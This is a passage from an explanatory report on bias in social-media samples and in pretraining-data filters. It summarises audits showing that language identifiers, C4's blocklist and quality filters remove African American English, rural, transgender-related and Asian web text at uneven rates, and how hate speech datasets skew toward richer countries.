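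Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, isolated the effect of geotagging by comparing two groups of Twitter users. From tweets sent between February 2014 and January 2015, they sampled two groups in each of the ten largest US metropolitan areas: 2,500 users who had attached GPS coordinates to tweets, and 2,500 who had typed a city into their profile, such as "Chicago" or "Chicago, IL". They estimated ages and genders from first names, using the same kind of baby-name records as Mislove and colleagues. The resulting averages are too high to take literally, but the same error affects both samples, so the difference between them is still informative.

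The GPS users were about two years younger on average than the profile users (36.2 against 38.4), slightly more likely to be women (51.5% against 49.3%), and posted more. The larger difference was in their language. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein identified the words most distinctive of each city and picked out the non-standard ones, which include regional slang such as "hella" and "yinz". These made up 3.9 of every 10,000 words in the GPS sample and 2.6 in the profile sample. A dialect researcher who used only geotagged tweets would find about 50% more local slang than one who used profiles.

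Some of that gap may exist because the profile sample excluded anyone who wrote their city as "ATL" or "Pixburgh". Pavalanathan and Eisenstein acknowledge that such people may also use more slang in their tweets. So neither sample shows how much slang Twitter users as a whole use.

The GPS sample had too many people from some counties and too few from others. Redrawing it to match each county's population barely changed the average age, the share of women or the use of slang. A dataset balanced by place may therefore still be demographically unbalanced.

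In *Who Tweets with Their Location?*, Sloan and Morgan (2015) found the opposite for age. They examined 23.8 million users who appeared in the 1% sample stream in April 2015 with at least one tweet that was not a retweet. Of these, 3.1% had sent a geotagged tweet. Geotaggers were slightly older than other users (21.6 years against 20.8 on average), and men and women used geotags at almost the same rate (4.2% and 4.1%).

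The two studies may both be right, because they compared different people. Sloan and Morgan took users from all over the world and compared those who geotagged with those who did not. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein compared geotaggers with Americans who had typed a city name neatly into their profiles, and who may be older than Twitter users in general. Sloan and Morgan could detect an age for only 0.2% of their users, and their software could process only English profiles. There is good evidence that geotaggers differ from other users, but it is still unclear whether they are younger.

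### English only, and no quiet users

After collecting posts, researchers commonly drop users who don't write in English, because most language software works best in English. They also commonly drop users who rarely post, because someone with three posts provides little to analyse and may be a spammer.

An and Weber state their rules unusually clearly. They kept an account only if it was set to English, had a written self-description, had sent more than 10 and fewer than 50,000 tweets, had at least 10 followers and was at least 10 days old. These rules and the removal of retweets discarded 31% of the tweets about flu and 42% of those about unemployment. The rules were likely to exclude newcomers with few followers, even when their tweets about losing a job were genuine.

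Pavalanathan and Eisenstein removed anyone who wrote more than 10% of their tweets in a language other than English. In Miami or Los Angeles, that excludes many people who switch between English and Spanish, including those whose English tweets would have been most useful for studying regional language. Language filters also misclassify some English as another language. The next section covers audits of this problem.

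Alizadeh and colleagues started with 30,000 users from each of several collections of US tweets. In the collections not already limited to English, the English rule removed between 4,433 and 5,004 users, or about one in six. A rule that an account must have sent at least 100 tweets removed up to 3,991 more. Together, these two steps, which researchers tend to describe as cleaning, removed more users than the rules against verified accounts, new accounts and job titles combined.

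### Four ways to sample a country

Alizadeh and colleagues tested which of four methods gives the best random sample of a country's Twitter users. For a month from 7 September 2022, they collected US tweets from the 1% sample stream and through three searches: for tweets tagged as American, for tweets tagged as American and written in English, and for tweets inside 9,541 small rectangles that covered the map. After cleaning, they kept 10,000 users from each collection.

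They compared the samples with the census by predicting each state's population from its number of sampled users, using a formula fitted to the other states. The table gives the average error for predictions from user counts alone and for predictions that also adjust for users' estimated ages.

| Method | Tweets collected | Accounts found | Error, no adjustment | Error, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
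| 1% sample stream | 174,084 | 94,250 | 27% | 21% |
| Map rectangles | 18,181,424 | 728,028 | 33% | 26% |
| Country search | 18,804,550 | 738,595 | 39% | 25% |
| Country and English search | 4,508,702 | 425,041 | 45% | 31% |

The 1% stream matched the census most closely, even though it produced by far the fewest tweets. It remained the closest match when Alizadeh and colleagues changed the cleaning rules and when they grouped the states into nine larger divisions.

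However, this test measures only whether a sample's users are spread across the states in the right proportions, so a sample could pass it with a badly skewed mix of ages and genders. On other measures, the 1% stream did no better than the other samples, or did worse. All four samples were more than 64% male, according to software that guesses gender from names and profile pictures, and the 1% stream had slightly fewer women than the others. People aged 19 to 29 made up 18% of its users, compared with about 27% in the other samples. Its users had also sent an average of 19,874 tweets each, against 10,000 to 12,000 for the others, which is expected because people who post more are more likely to be selected.

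All four samples also share a limitation, since each contains only people who had tagged a tweet with a US location. Americans who never use geotags, the great majority, had no chance of selection, and comparing the samples with one another cannot reveal this omission.

Every Twitter account has an identification number, so researchers can also sample accounts by generating random numbers and checking which ones exist, much as pollsters once dialled random telephone numbers. This gives quiet accounts the same chance of being selected as busy ones. Alizadeh and colleagues found about 357,000 accounts this way, but only 127 had tweets tagged in the United States. They abandoned the method as impractical.

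### Access since 2023

Twitter (now X) ended free access to its API in February 2023. It then sold access in packages, the largest of which cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. Reddit began charging heavy users of its API in July 2023 but kept a limited free allowance. It had already cut off Pushshift, an archive that had supplied much of the Reddit data in academic research. Meta and TikTok opened research interfaces that year, but applicants need approval. Meta also restricts exporting posts, which makes its interface unsuitable for building a training set.

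In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to give qualified researchers access to public data. Alizadeh and colleagues noted in 2024 that X had begun to accept applications under this law. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that is not public. Both routes are for studying risks to people in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, so a team that wants to collect Nigerian English to improve a chatbot would have difficulty qualifying.

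The loss of free access makes samples harder to check as well as to collect. The review *Sampling Twitter users for social science research* points out that a random sample requires a sampling frame. Few people outside X can now afford to build one. Someone who buys a sample of posts from X has no cheap way to repeat Morstatter and colleagues' test and find out what is missing. Alizadeh and colleagues wanted to know whether their results would change if they kept accounts with fewer than 100 tweets, but by then they could no longer look up the extra users, so they could test only a stricter rule.

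Older collections are also hard to reuse. Pfeffer and colleagues collected a full day of tweets, but Twitter's terms allowed them to publish only the tweets' identification numbers. Anyone else must ask X for the text or ask the team to collaborate. Users or the platform will have removed many of those tweets since, so a dataset rebuilt from the numbers will lack them. The same researchers made an educated guess that people had sent close to 3 trillion tweets by late 2022, and estimated that about 900 billion were still public.

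Some researchers have moved to Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter that lets anyone receive every public post for free. This is better for sampling than Twitter's free access was, because researchers can list every account that posts and draw from them at random. But the sample can represent only Bluesky's users, who are far fewer than X's and include many people who left X because they disliked how it had changed.

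## Audits of the filters that remove text

Before developers train a language model, they use software to filter out much of the text they have collected. Most large pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam, pornography and computer code as well as ordinary writing. To test whether a filter removes some people's writing more often than others', researchers run it on text whose authors or subjects they know something about and compare how much of each group's text it discards.

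### How the filters work

A language identifier is trained on samples of each language and uses the words and short sequences of letters common in each to estimate the probability that a new text is in that language. Developers who want only English keep the pages whose probability of being English meets a threshold. For C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a widely used English corpus taken from Common Crawl's April 2019 pages, the threshold was 99%, which excludes many pages that the identifier rated as very probably English. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists lower thresholds for other projects, such as 65% for the RefinedWeb corpus and 50% for Meta's LLaMA models.

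A language identifier cannot output a language it was not trained on. The eight identifiers listed in *CommonLID* (2026) cover between 99 and 1,868 languages. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), an identifier may label text in a language it doesn't cover as a closely related language it does cover. The text is then missing from datasets of its own language, and *OpenLID-v3* (2026) warns that it also contaminates the dataset of the other language. *AfroScope* (2026) describes African languages as especially hard to identify and notes that the errors carry over into later filtering steps.

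A blocklist filter checks each page against a list of words and discards the whole page if it finds any of them. The list used for C4 includes slurs, but also "sex" and "porn", and its compilers originally wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. A missing suggestion barely affects a user, but applying the same rule to a corpus deletes every article that mentions sex education. Developers also use other kinds of filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical documents about language models and their training data, and sorted the filters that developers used to reduce harmful content into eight kinds.

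Quality filters keep text that developers regard as well written or useful. Some use fixed rules, such as those for the Gopher model, which discard pages that are too short, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or have too few common words such as "the" and "that". For other filters, developers train a program to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. The program then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the reference. A third method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and measures how well it predicts each page. More recently, as Ziems and colleagues describe, developers have prompted large language models to rate pages against a written definition of quality.

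### Finding African American English in millions of texts

People rarely state their race in web pages or tweets, so most audits that compare racial groups rely on one model built to find text that resembles African American English (AAE). The model comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016).

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013 and kept the 90 million that had coordinates inside a US census block group. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. They looked up the racial make-up of the block group where each tweet was sent and averaged the figures for each user. Someone who tweeted from block groups that were on average 60% Black received a value of 0.6 for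 "Black", whatever that person's own race.

The model contains four lists of word frequencies, one each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. It assigns every word of every tweet to one of the lists. The chance that it assigns a word to list *k* is proportional to

(frequency of the word in list *k*) × (*n_k* + 10*p_k*) ÷ (*n* + 10),

where *n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *n_k* is how many of those it currently assigns to list *k*, and *p_k* is the group's share of the user's neighbourhoods. The program goes through all the tweets 300 times and updates the lists as it goes, so they gradually come to hold the words most typical of each kind of neighbourhood.

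The number 10 means that the neighbourhood counts for as much as ten words of text. Suppose a user has a value of 0.6 for "Black", and the model assigns five of a tweet's six other words to the Black-aligned list. The right-hand factor is then (5 + 6) ÷ 16, or 0.69. If the model assigns none of the six to that list, the factor falls to 0.38. The model can therefore classify a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood as white-aligned on the basis of its words. For text without a location, such as a web page, the model can use only the words.

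A text's AAE score is the share of its words that the model attributes to the Black-aligned list. Researchers commonly call a tweet AAE-aligned if the score is above 80%. For web pages, they often use the highest-scoring of the four categories.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against what linguists knew about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "sholl" for "sure", 30 were at least as common in the Black-aligned list as in the others, and 13 were at least a hundred times as common. Three grammatical constructions, including the "be" in "I be tripping", appeared between 9 and 14 times as often in tweets by AAE-aligned users as in tweets by white-aligned users. This is good evidence that the model works on tweets. However, the constructions were most frequent in tweets that scored between 70% and 80%, and less frequent above that, perhaps because the highest-scoring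 tweets were shorter.

The model's "Asian" list is much less reliable. It was full of words from foreign languages and had little connection with where Asian Americans lived. All the tweets came from people who used geotags, and the studies in the previous section found that these people differ from other users. The model also identifies a way of writing rather than a race, since many Black Americans don't write in AAE and some people who do are not Black.

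### Tweets that software took for Danish

The popular free language identifier langid.py classified the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish, with more than 99.9% confidence. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) give this example in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, where they tested four identifiers on 20,000 tweets. Tweets aligned with African-American English (AAE) tend to be shorter than white-aligned ones, and short texts are harder to identify. To separate the effect of dialect from that of length, they sorted the tweets into four length ranges and drew 2,500 AAE-aligned and 2,500 white-aligned tweets from each. They read several hundred and found that nearly all were in English, so a perfect identifier would have classified close to 100% of the tweets in every group as English.

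The table gives the percentage of tweets that each identifier recognised as English, with AAE-aligned tweets first and white-aligned tweets second.

| Words in the tweet | Twitter | IBM | Microsoft | langid.py |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 54.0 / 73.7 | 62.8 / 77.9 | 87.6 / 94.2 | 68.0 / 70.8 |
| 6–10 | 87.5 / 91.5 | 91.9 / 95.7 | 98.5 / 99.6 | 84.6 / 91.6 |
| 11–15 | 95.7 / 96.0 | 96.4 / 99.0 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 93.0 / 98.0 |
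| More than 15 | 98.5 / 95.1 | 98.0 / 99.6 | 99.5 / 99.9 | 96.2 / 99.8 |

Twitter's own identifier had the largest gap. Among tweets of five words or fewer, it labelled 54.0% of the AAE-aligned ones and 73.7% of the white-aligned ones as English. If a researcher studied Americans' opinions of a politician using only the short tweets labelled as English, Black users' opinions would appear 27% less often than they should relative to white users' opinions (1 − 54.0 ÷ 73.7), assuming the two kinds of tweet stand for the two groups of users. Tweets this short made up 41.7% of all AAE-aligned tweets.

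The gaps mostly shrank as tweets got longer, and Twitter's identifier did slightly better on AAE-aligned tweets once they passed 15 words. The exception was langid.py, whose gap was smallest for the shortest tweets because it did badly on those tweets for every group.

The 27% is therefore a worst case, and the 2016 study gives a better idea of the average. In tweets of all lengths, langid.py classified 13.2% of those by AAE-aligned users and 7.6% of those by white-aligned users as something other than English. A researcher who relied on it would keep 86.8% of the AAE-aligned tweets and 92.4% of the white-aligned ones, so AAE would be underrepresented by about 6%. With Twitter's labels the figure is 3% or 8%, depending on how the researcher treats tweets with no label. Blodgett and colleagues read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were clearly in another language. They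 also nearly closed the gap by combining langid.py with their own word lists. Other researchers have worked on identifiers trained on wider samples of language.

These identifiers are now old. *OpenLID-v3* reports that large corpora mostly use a newer type, built with a program called fastText. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested a fastText identifier on web pages and found that it also gave lower English scores to pages labelled as AAE than to pages labelled as white mainstream English.

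### What C4's blocklist removed

People outside a company rarely see what its filters removed. C4's creators had published their scripts, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) were able to rebuild the corpus with and without the blocklist and compare the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

The blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it cut the number of words by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 words and the remaining ones about 430, probably partly because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. Much of the removed text was not pornographic. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, the mainly sexual clusters held 31% of them. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics.

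They then used the 2016 model to label each document by dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents labelled AAE and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of white-aligned documents and 7.2% of the rest. A document labelled AAE was therefore nearly seven times as likely to be removed as a white-aligned one. Part of the gap is probably due to the list including a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence.

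In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were white-aligned and 0.07% were AAE. The blocklist explains very little of the AAE shortage, because Deas and colleagues found that AAE made up only 0.11% of the version without it. Both shares are far below the roughly 13% of the US population who are Black, although many Black Americans don't write in AAE. The rest of the gap must come from who publishes web pages, from C4's other filters, or from the model's failure to recognise AAE outside Twitter.

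Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text and report what their filters exclude. They also predicted that models trained on C4 would perform poorly for the groups whose text was missing. They did not compare models trained with and without the blocklist, so they did not test this prediction.

### Text by a group and text about it

A filter can remove text written by members of a group, text about the group, or both. A blocklist will keep a gay man's blog about gardening but remove a hostile article by someone else about gay men's sex lives. Removing the article would change what a model learns about gay men, possibly for the better. A filter that removed the blog would instead give the model less of a gay man's own writing to learn from.

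Besides dialect, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity term and found that the blocklist was most likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation, including "heterosexual". They then read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. The list mostly removed what its users wanted removed, but it also discarded a fair amount of text about same-sex marriage and relationships. These results don't directly show whether gay and lesbian authors lost more text than others.

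In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) took about 100,000 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and found the sentences that mentioned people of a particular gender or region. They tested four filters: C4's blocklist, a list of slurs, and two programs trained to detect abuse. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. Guardrails don't remove training text, but they may block topics that developers have already filtered out of the training data.

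C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. All three guardrails showed the same pattern. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The slur list flagged a smaller share of sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%).

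These percentages are shares of the sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not the rates at which filters remove text about each group. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention group A and 1,000 mention group B. The filters flag 10 of the sentences about A, including 8 flagged by the blocklist, and 100 of the sentences about B, including 50 flagged by the blocklist. The blocklist's rate would be 80% for A and 50% for B, even though it flagged more than six times as many sentences about B. The results do show that when a sentence about transgender people is flagged, C4's blocklist is usually one of the filters that flagged it. To learn whether such sentences are removed more often overall, researchers would need the same figures for all sentences.

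The blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, far above the rates for other regions. These rates may come from large numbers of near-identical adverts, in which case they reflect one kind of spam more than how filters treat Central Americans.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and say which they would remove. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guardrails. One sentence they would have kept was a remark about a drag queen in a film. The students might have kept fewer sentences in a random sample of flagged text, because the team deliberately chose many on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be borderline.

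The students' reasons show how much the decision to remove a sentence depends on values. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as objects, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible. Some adverts in one set are very similar to adverts in the other. The students did not have to consider whole-document filters, which can remove thousands of harmless words from a corpus because of one flagged sentence.

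### Wikipedia and Reddit as standards of quality

A quality filter trained on examples favors text that resembles them. To train the filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that most Wikipedia editors are men, that few come from rural areas, and that the upvotes came from Reddit's mostly young and male users. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the main sources were the BBC, the *Guardian* and large American newspapers.

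OpenAI did not release its filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They trained it on 240 million words of reference text and 240 million words of random web text, and it distinguished them with about 92% accuracy. They then needed writing that came from many places but was otherwise similar, so they used 910,000 articles that students at 1,410 US high schools published in their school newspapers between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's ZIP code to find census figures for the area.

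The filter gave each article a score from 0 to 1 (converted here to points out of 100) for how likely it was to be "high quality". For 968 of the schools, Gururangan and colleagues estimated how the average score varied with each of several facts about the school, holding the others constant. A school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 points below one in an entirely urban county. A school in an area where 60% of adults had degrees scored 2.4 points above one in an area where 20% did. Each doubling of local house prices added 1 point, and each doubling of student numbers added 0.6. Together, these differences mean that a large school in a rich, well-educated city might score 12 or 13 points above a school a quarter of its size in a poor rural county where houses cost a quarter as much.

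The difference is real, but these facts together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

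The comparison between schools did not account for subject matter. Students at big city schools may write more about national politics, and students at small rural schools more about the school play. If so, the filter would favour the city schools even if all the students wrote in the same style. The filter removes rural students' text in either case, but a developer could correct fairly easily for subject matter and much less easily for style.

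Gururangan and colleagues tested the defence that such a filter rewards good writing, which better-funded schools may produce more of. They compared its scores with three other standards and found that it measures neither accuracy nor skill. The filter gave articles from reliable and unreliable news sources similar scores. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks, and essays answering a question about advertising scored far above the rest. It also gave lower scores to Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry than to fan fiction.

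OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so a lower score made a page less likely to enter the corpus but did not rule it out.

### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and all of these came from one country. Lucy and colleagues studied a broader range of web authors by using the "about" pages on which many website owners describe themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million sites with such pages in Common Crawl, used software to extract each owner's location, occupation and interests from those pages, and then ran six quality filters and four language identifiers on a different page from the same site.

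Some of the regional gaps were small. The Gopher rules discarded 26% of pages from Northern Europe, the lowest share of any region, and 31% from Eastern Asia, the highest. Subject made a much bigger difference. The same rules discarded 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion. Shop pages, which tend to be lists of products with few complete sentences, may explain part of the fashion figure.

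The largest regional gap that Lucy and colleagues highlight came from a language identifier called CLD2, which was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. CLD2 discarded only about 5% of all pages, so the great majority of Eastern Asian pages still passed. Part of the gap was due to subject, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a category dominated by industrial equipment. But after the researchers adjusted for subject and length, all four language identifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores. The researchers explain that the identifiers misclassified English text full of local names as another language, and that some pages contained two languages, such as English alongside Chinese. Discarding a bilingual page removes its English text too.

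Two other results were unexpected. The filters kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, although organisations can pay editors. The Gopher rules discarded 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. A country's filter scores also had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product, whereas another study found that a quality filter favoured school newspapers in rich areas. These findings may not conflict, because the two studies compare different people. People in a poor country who run a website in English with an "about" page are likely to be much better off than their neighbours, and may write rather like website owners elsewhere.

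The design of Lucy and colleagues' study probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are. They began with pages that fastText had rated at least 50% likely to be English, which excluded any English pages it had misjudged. They also chose not to infer race or gender, and the websites they studied do not include ordinary social-media accounts.

### Newer corpora and newer filters

Deas and colleagues used the 2016 model to count AAE documents in 12 corpora built since C4, all mainly English and open to the public. The shares of AAE documents in the corpora they scanned in full were as follows.

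| Corpus | Documents | Labelled AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 165 million | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

Deas and colleagues sampled four larger corpora and report AAE shares of 0.01% to 0.18%. For two of the four, the percentages don't match the counts printed beside them, so the full scans are more reliable. Newer corpora do not generally have a larger AAE share than C4. FineWeb-Edu has the lowest share. Its developers trained a classifier on a language model's judgements and kept only the pages from an earlier corpus, FineWeb, that the classifier rated as educational. This filtering cut the AAE share from 0.03%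 in FineWeb to about a thirtieth of that. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because it was not intended to cover everyday language.

They also tested 16 filters, including several that use large language models as judges. They took web pages that the 2016 model rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be white-aligned. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to the AAE pages. The test compared average scores rather than counting removals, so it shows the direction of the bias but not how much text a corpus would lose.

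Length may account for part of the difference. The AAE pages averaged 510 words and the white-aligned pages 785, and Lucy and colleagues had found that longer pages scored higher on all but one of the trained filters they tested. Subject may also matter. Many of the pages that the 2016 model labels AAE are about rappers, and in Lucy and colleagues' study, filters trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to pages about music. This may explain why two of the three filters that did not penalise AAE pages were ones that used Wikipedia as their standard of quality, even though Wikipedia is written in formal English.

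In a second test, more relevant to social media, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on AAE from transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The filters therefore seem fairly tolerant of natural spoken AAE, but the web contains few transcripts of it. Much of the AAE a web crawler can find is in the forms the filters score lower.

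### Checking the labels with native speakers

Every figure above for AAE depends on the 2016 model, which was trained on tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE, all with training in linguistics or computational linguistics, to read a sample of the C4 documents that the model had labelled AAE. They judged 1,054 texts in total.

| Model's AAE score | Documents in C4 | Share in which speakers found AAE |
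|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

In every score range, most of the documents labelled as AAE had no recognisable features of it. The labels were least accurate where the model was most confident. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. On Twitter, people in Black neighbourhoods mention these names more often than others do, so a page containing only rappers' names gets a very high score. The speakers also found pages in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some spellings with AAE.

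Many of the documents that did contain African American English (AAE) were poor examples of it. The AAE speakers thought that 51% of those in C4 were unlikely to have been written by native speakers, and that machines had written most of these. Others came from companies imitating AAE in their marketing. Of the C4 documents labelled AAE, 12% shared a run of at least eight words or word fragments with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 would be trained on little AAE, and a good part of that would be imitation or song lyrics.

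Weighted by the number of documents in each range, the speakers confirmed about 42% of the labels. If that rate held for every document labelled AAE, the true share of AAE in C4 would be closer to 0.03% than 0.07%. However, the speakers judged only documents with scores above 50%, and only about 60,000 of the 280,000 documents that the model labelled AAE scored that high. The rest got the label because AAE scored highest of the four categories, though below 50%, and nobody has reported how many of those labels are correct.

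The blocklist result is more reliable than the counts. False labels on pages of rap titles and spam don't seem to explain the 42% removal rate, because the speakers found AAE more often in the documents that the blocklist had removed than in those it had kept. This suggests that it removed more than 42% of the documents with real AAE. In a separate check using a program that detects grammatical features, all 17 features it covers became rarer after the blocklist was applied. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", such as "he running", declined the most. Linguists associate some features more with Southern or working-class speakers, so the blocklist may also have changed which AAE speakers the corpus represents.

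The language-identification results are safer still, because they concern tweets, the kind of text on which Blodgett and colleagues built and checked the model.

The native speakers read only documents that the model had labelled AAE, so they could not find AAE that the model had missed. C4 has about 357 million documents labelled white-aligned. If one in a thousand of those contained AAE, that would be about 357,000 documents, more than the total labelled AAE.

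## Counts of languages and countries in finished datasets

Counts of whose text is in a finished dataset measure the combined effect of every earlier step, from internet access to filtering, but can't show at which step a group dropped out. Most such counts are of languages, because software can usually identify a text's language from the text itself. Counting countries requires information about each author. Hardly any dataset records authors' age, race or income.

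### Seventy-five hate speech datasets

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, looked for hate speech datasets in eight languages that are common on social media. They found 143 candidates through a catalogue, an earlier survey and Google searches, and kept the 75 that were documented, were obtainable and covered attacks on people because of their identity. Of these, 29 (39%) were in English, as were 41% of the labelled posts. Another 12 datasets were in Arabic, 7 each in Spanish and German, 6 each in Turkish and French, 5 in Portuguese and 3 in Indonesian.

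The English share of the surveyed datasets fell steadily from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. The 2023 figure is cumulative and covers all 75 datasets, so English must have an even smaller share of the newest ones. But these shares cover only eight chosen languages, so they would exclude a Hindi or Swahili dataset. The survey also omits datasets that are unavailable outside the original team. Tonneau and colleagues could not obtain half of the Indonesian datasets and 38% of the Portuguese datasets they identified.

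Counting by language groups together everyone who writes in English, although people in different countries use different insults and aim them at different targets. The Spanish verb "fregar" can sound misogynistic in Spain but not in Ecuador. The Fulani, an ethnic group, are a major target of online hatred in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain, so a detector trained on American and British posts has little chance to learn to recognize abuse of them.

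Tonneau and colleagues tried to find the country of each tweet's author in English, Arabic and Spanish datasets drawn from Twitter. They obtained tweet IDs for 9 of the 15 English datasets, 6 of the 11 Arabic ones and 4 of the 6 Spanish ones, and used Twitter's API to look up each tweet's geotag and its author's profile. If a tweet had a geotag, they assigned its author to that country. Otherwise they ran the location in the profile through Google's geocoding software, which converts place names into map locations. They checked 50 of these matches by hand in each language and found that 92% to 96% were right. They also read 50 locations that the software had failed to place and could place 12% to 16% of them by hand, including "Down Under" for Australia.

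The method was accurate when it produced a location, but it did so for only 50,116 English tweets, or 8% of the posts in the English datasets, compared with 27% for Spanish and 52% for Arabic. Most of the English posts were lost before geocoding, because the team had identification numbers for only 156,000 of roughly 630,000 posts (a total inferred from the 8% figure). The rest came from other platforms, from people who wrote examples specially, or from Twitter datasets whose numbers the team could not get. The team located about a third of the English tweets with numbers. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that users in some countries may state their location more readily than users in others. Twitter also deletes some hateful posts, so the tweets still available may have been milder than the original datasets as a whole.

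Among the writers who could be located, most who wrote in English were in the United States or Britain, most who wrote in Spanish were in Chile or Spain, and most who wrote in Arabic were in Jordan.

### Twitter's users or the researchers' choices

Tonneau and colleagues compared these authors with three larger populations. They drew Twitter users from the nearly complete day of tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues collected in 2022, in which 17 million users wrote in English, 5 million in Spanish and 2 million in Arabic. They used Facebook and Instagram users aged 13 and over, whom Facebook counts by country and language for its advertisers, to represent social-media users in general. They used official statistics for all speakers of each language.

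Compared with Facebook and Instagram users or with all speakers of each language, the English datasets had too many authors from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and too few from India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The Spanish datasets had too few from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, and the Arabic datasets had too few from Egypt, Algeria and Iraq. In general, richer countries were overrepresented.

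If the people whose tweets are in a dataset are spread across countries in the same way as Twitter's users, the imbalance comes from who uses Twitter; otherwise, the researchers' choice of tweets must have contributed. The correlation between the two sets of country shares was 0.99 for English, 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that Twitter's user base accounts for much of the English imbalance, and that sampling decisions matter more for the other two languages. Those decisions were mostly deliberate. The team behind the largest Arabic dataset looked for users in Jordan, and one Spanish dataset came from a search for Chilean expressions. A Jordanian dataset is a sensible basis for a detector used in Jordan, and becomes a problem only if someone takes it to represent Arabic speakers everywhere. Because the analysis pools all the tweets in a language, the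 Arabic result also reflects that one large dataset more than a typical one.

The correlation of 0.99 makes the English datasets look closer to Twitter than they are. Suppose five countries have 50%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% of Twitter's English-speaking users, and 70%, 17%, 3%, 2% and 2% of a dataset's authors. The correlation is 0.99 because the biggest country dominates both lists, yet the third country's share of the dataset is less than half its share of Twitter's English-speaking users. Tonneau and colleagues found large gaps between the English datasets and Twitter. They think sampling contributed to these gaps too, although the creators of English datasets almost never mention focusing on a country.

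Annotators can come from somewhere else again. In one large English dataset, 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the tweets were in Venezuela.

### Languages in Common Crawl

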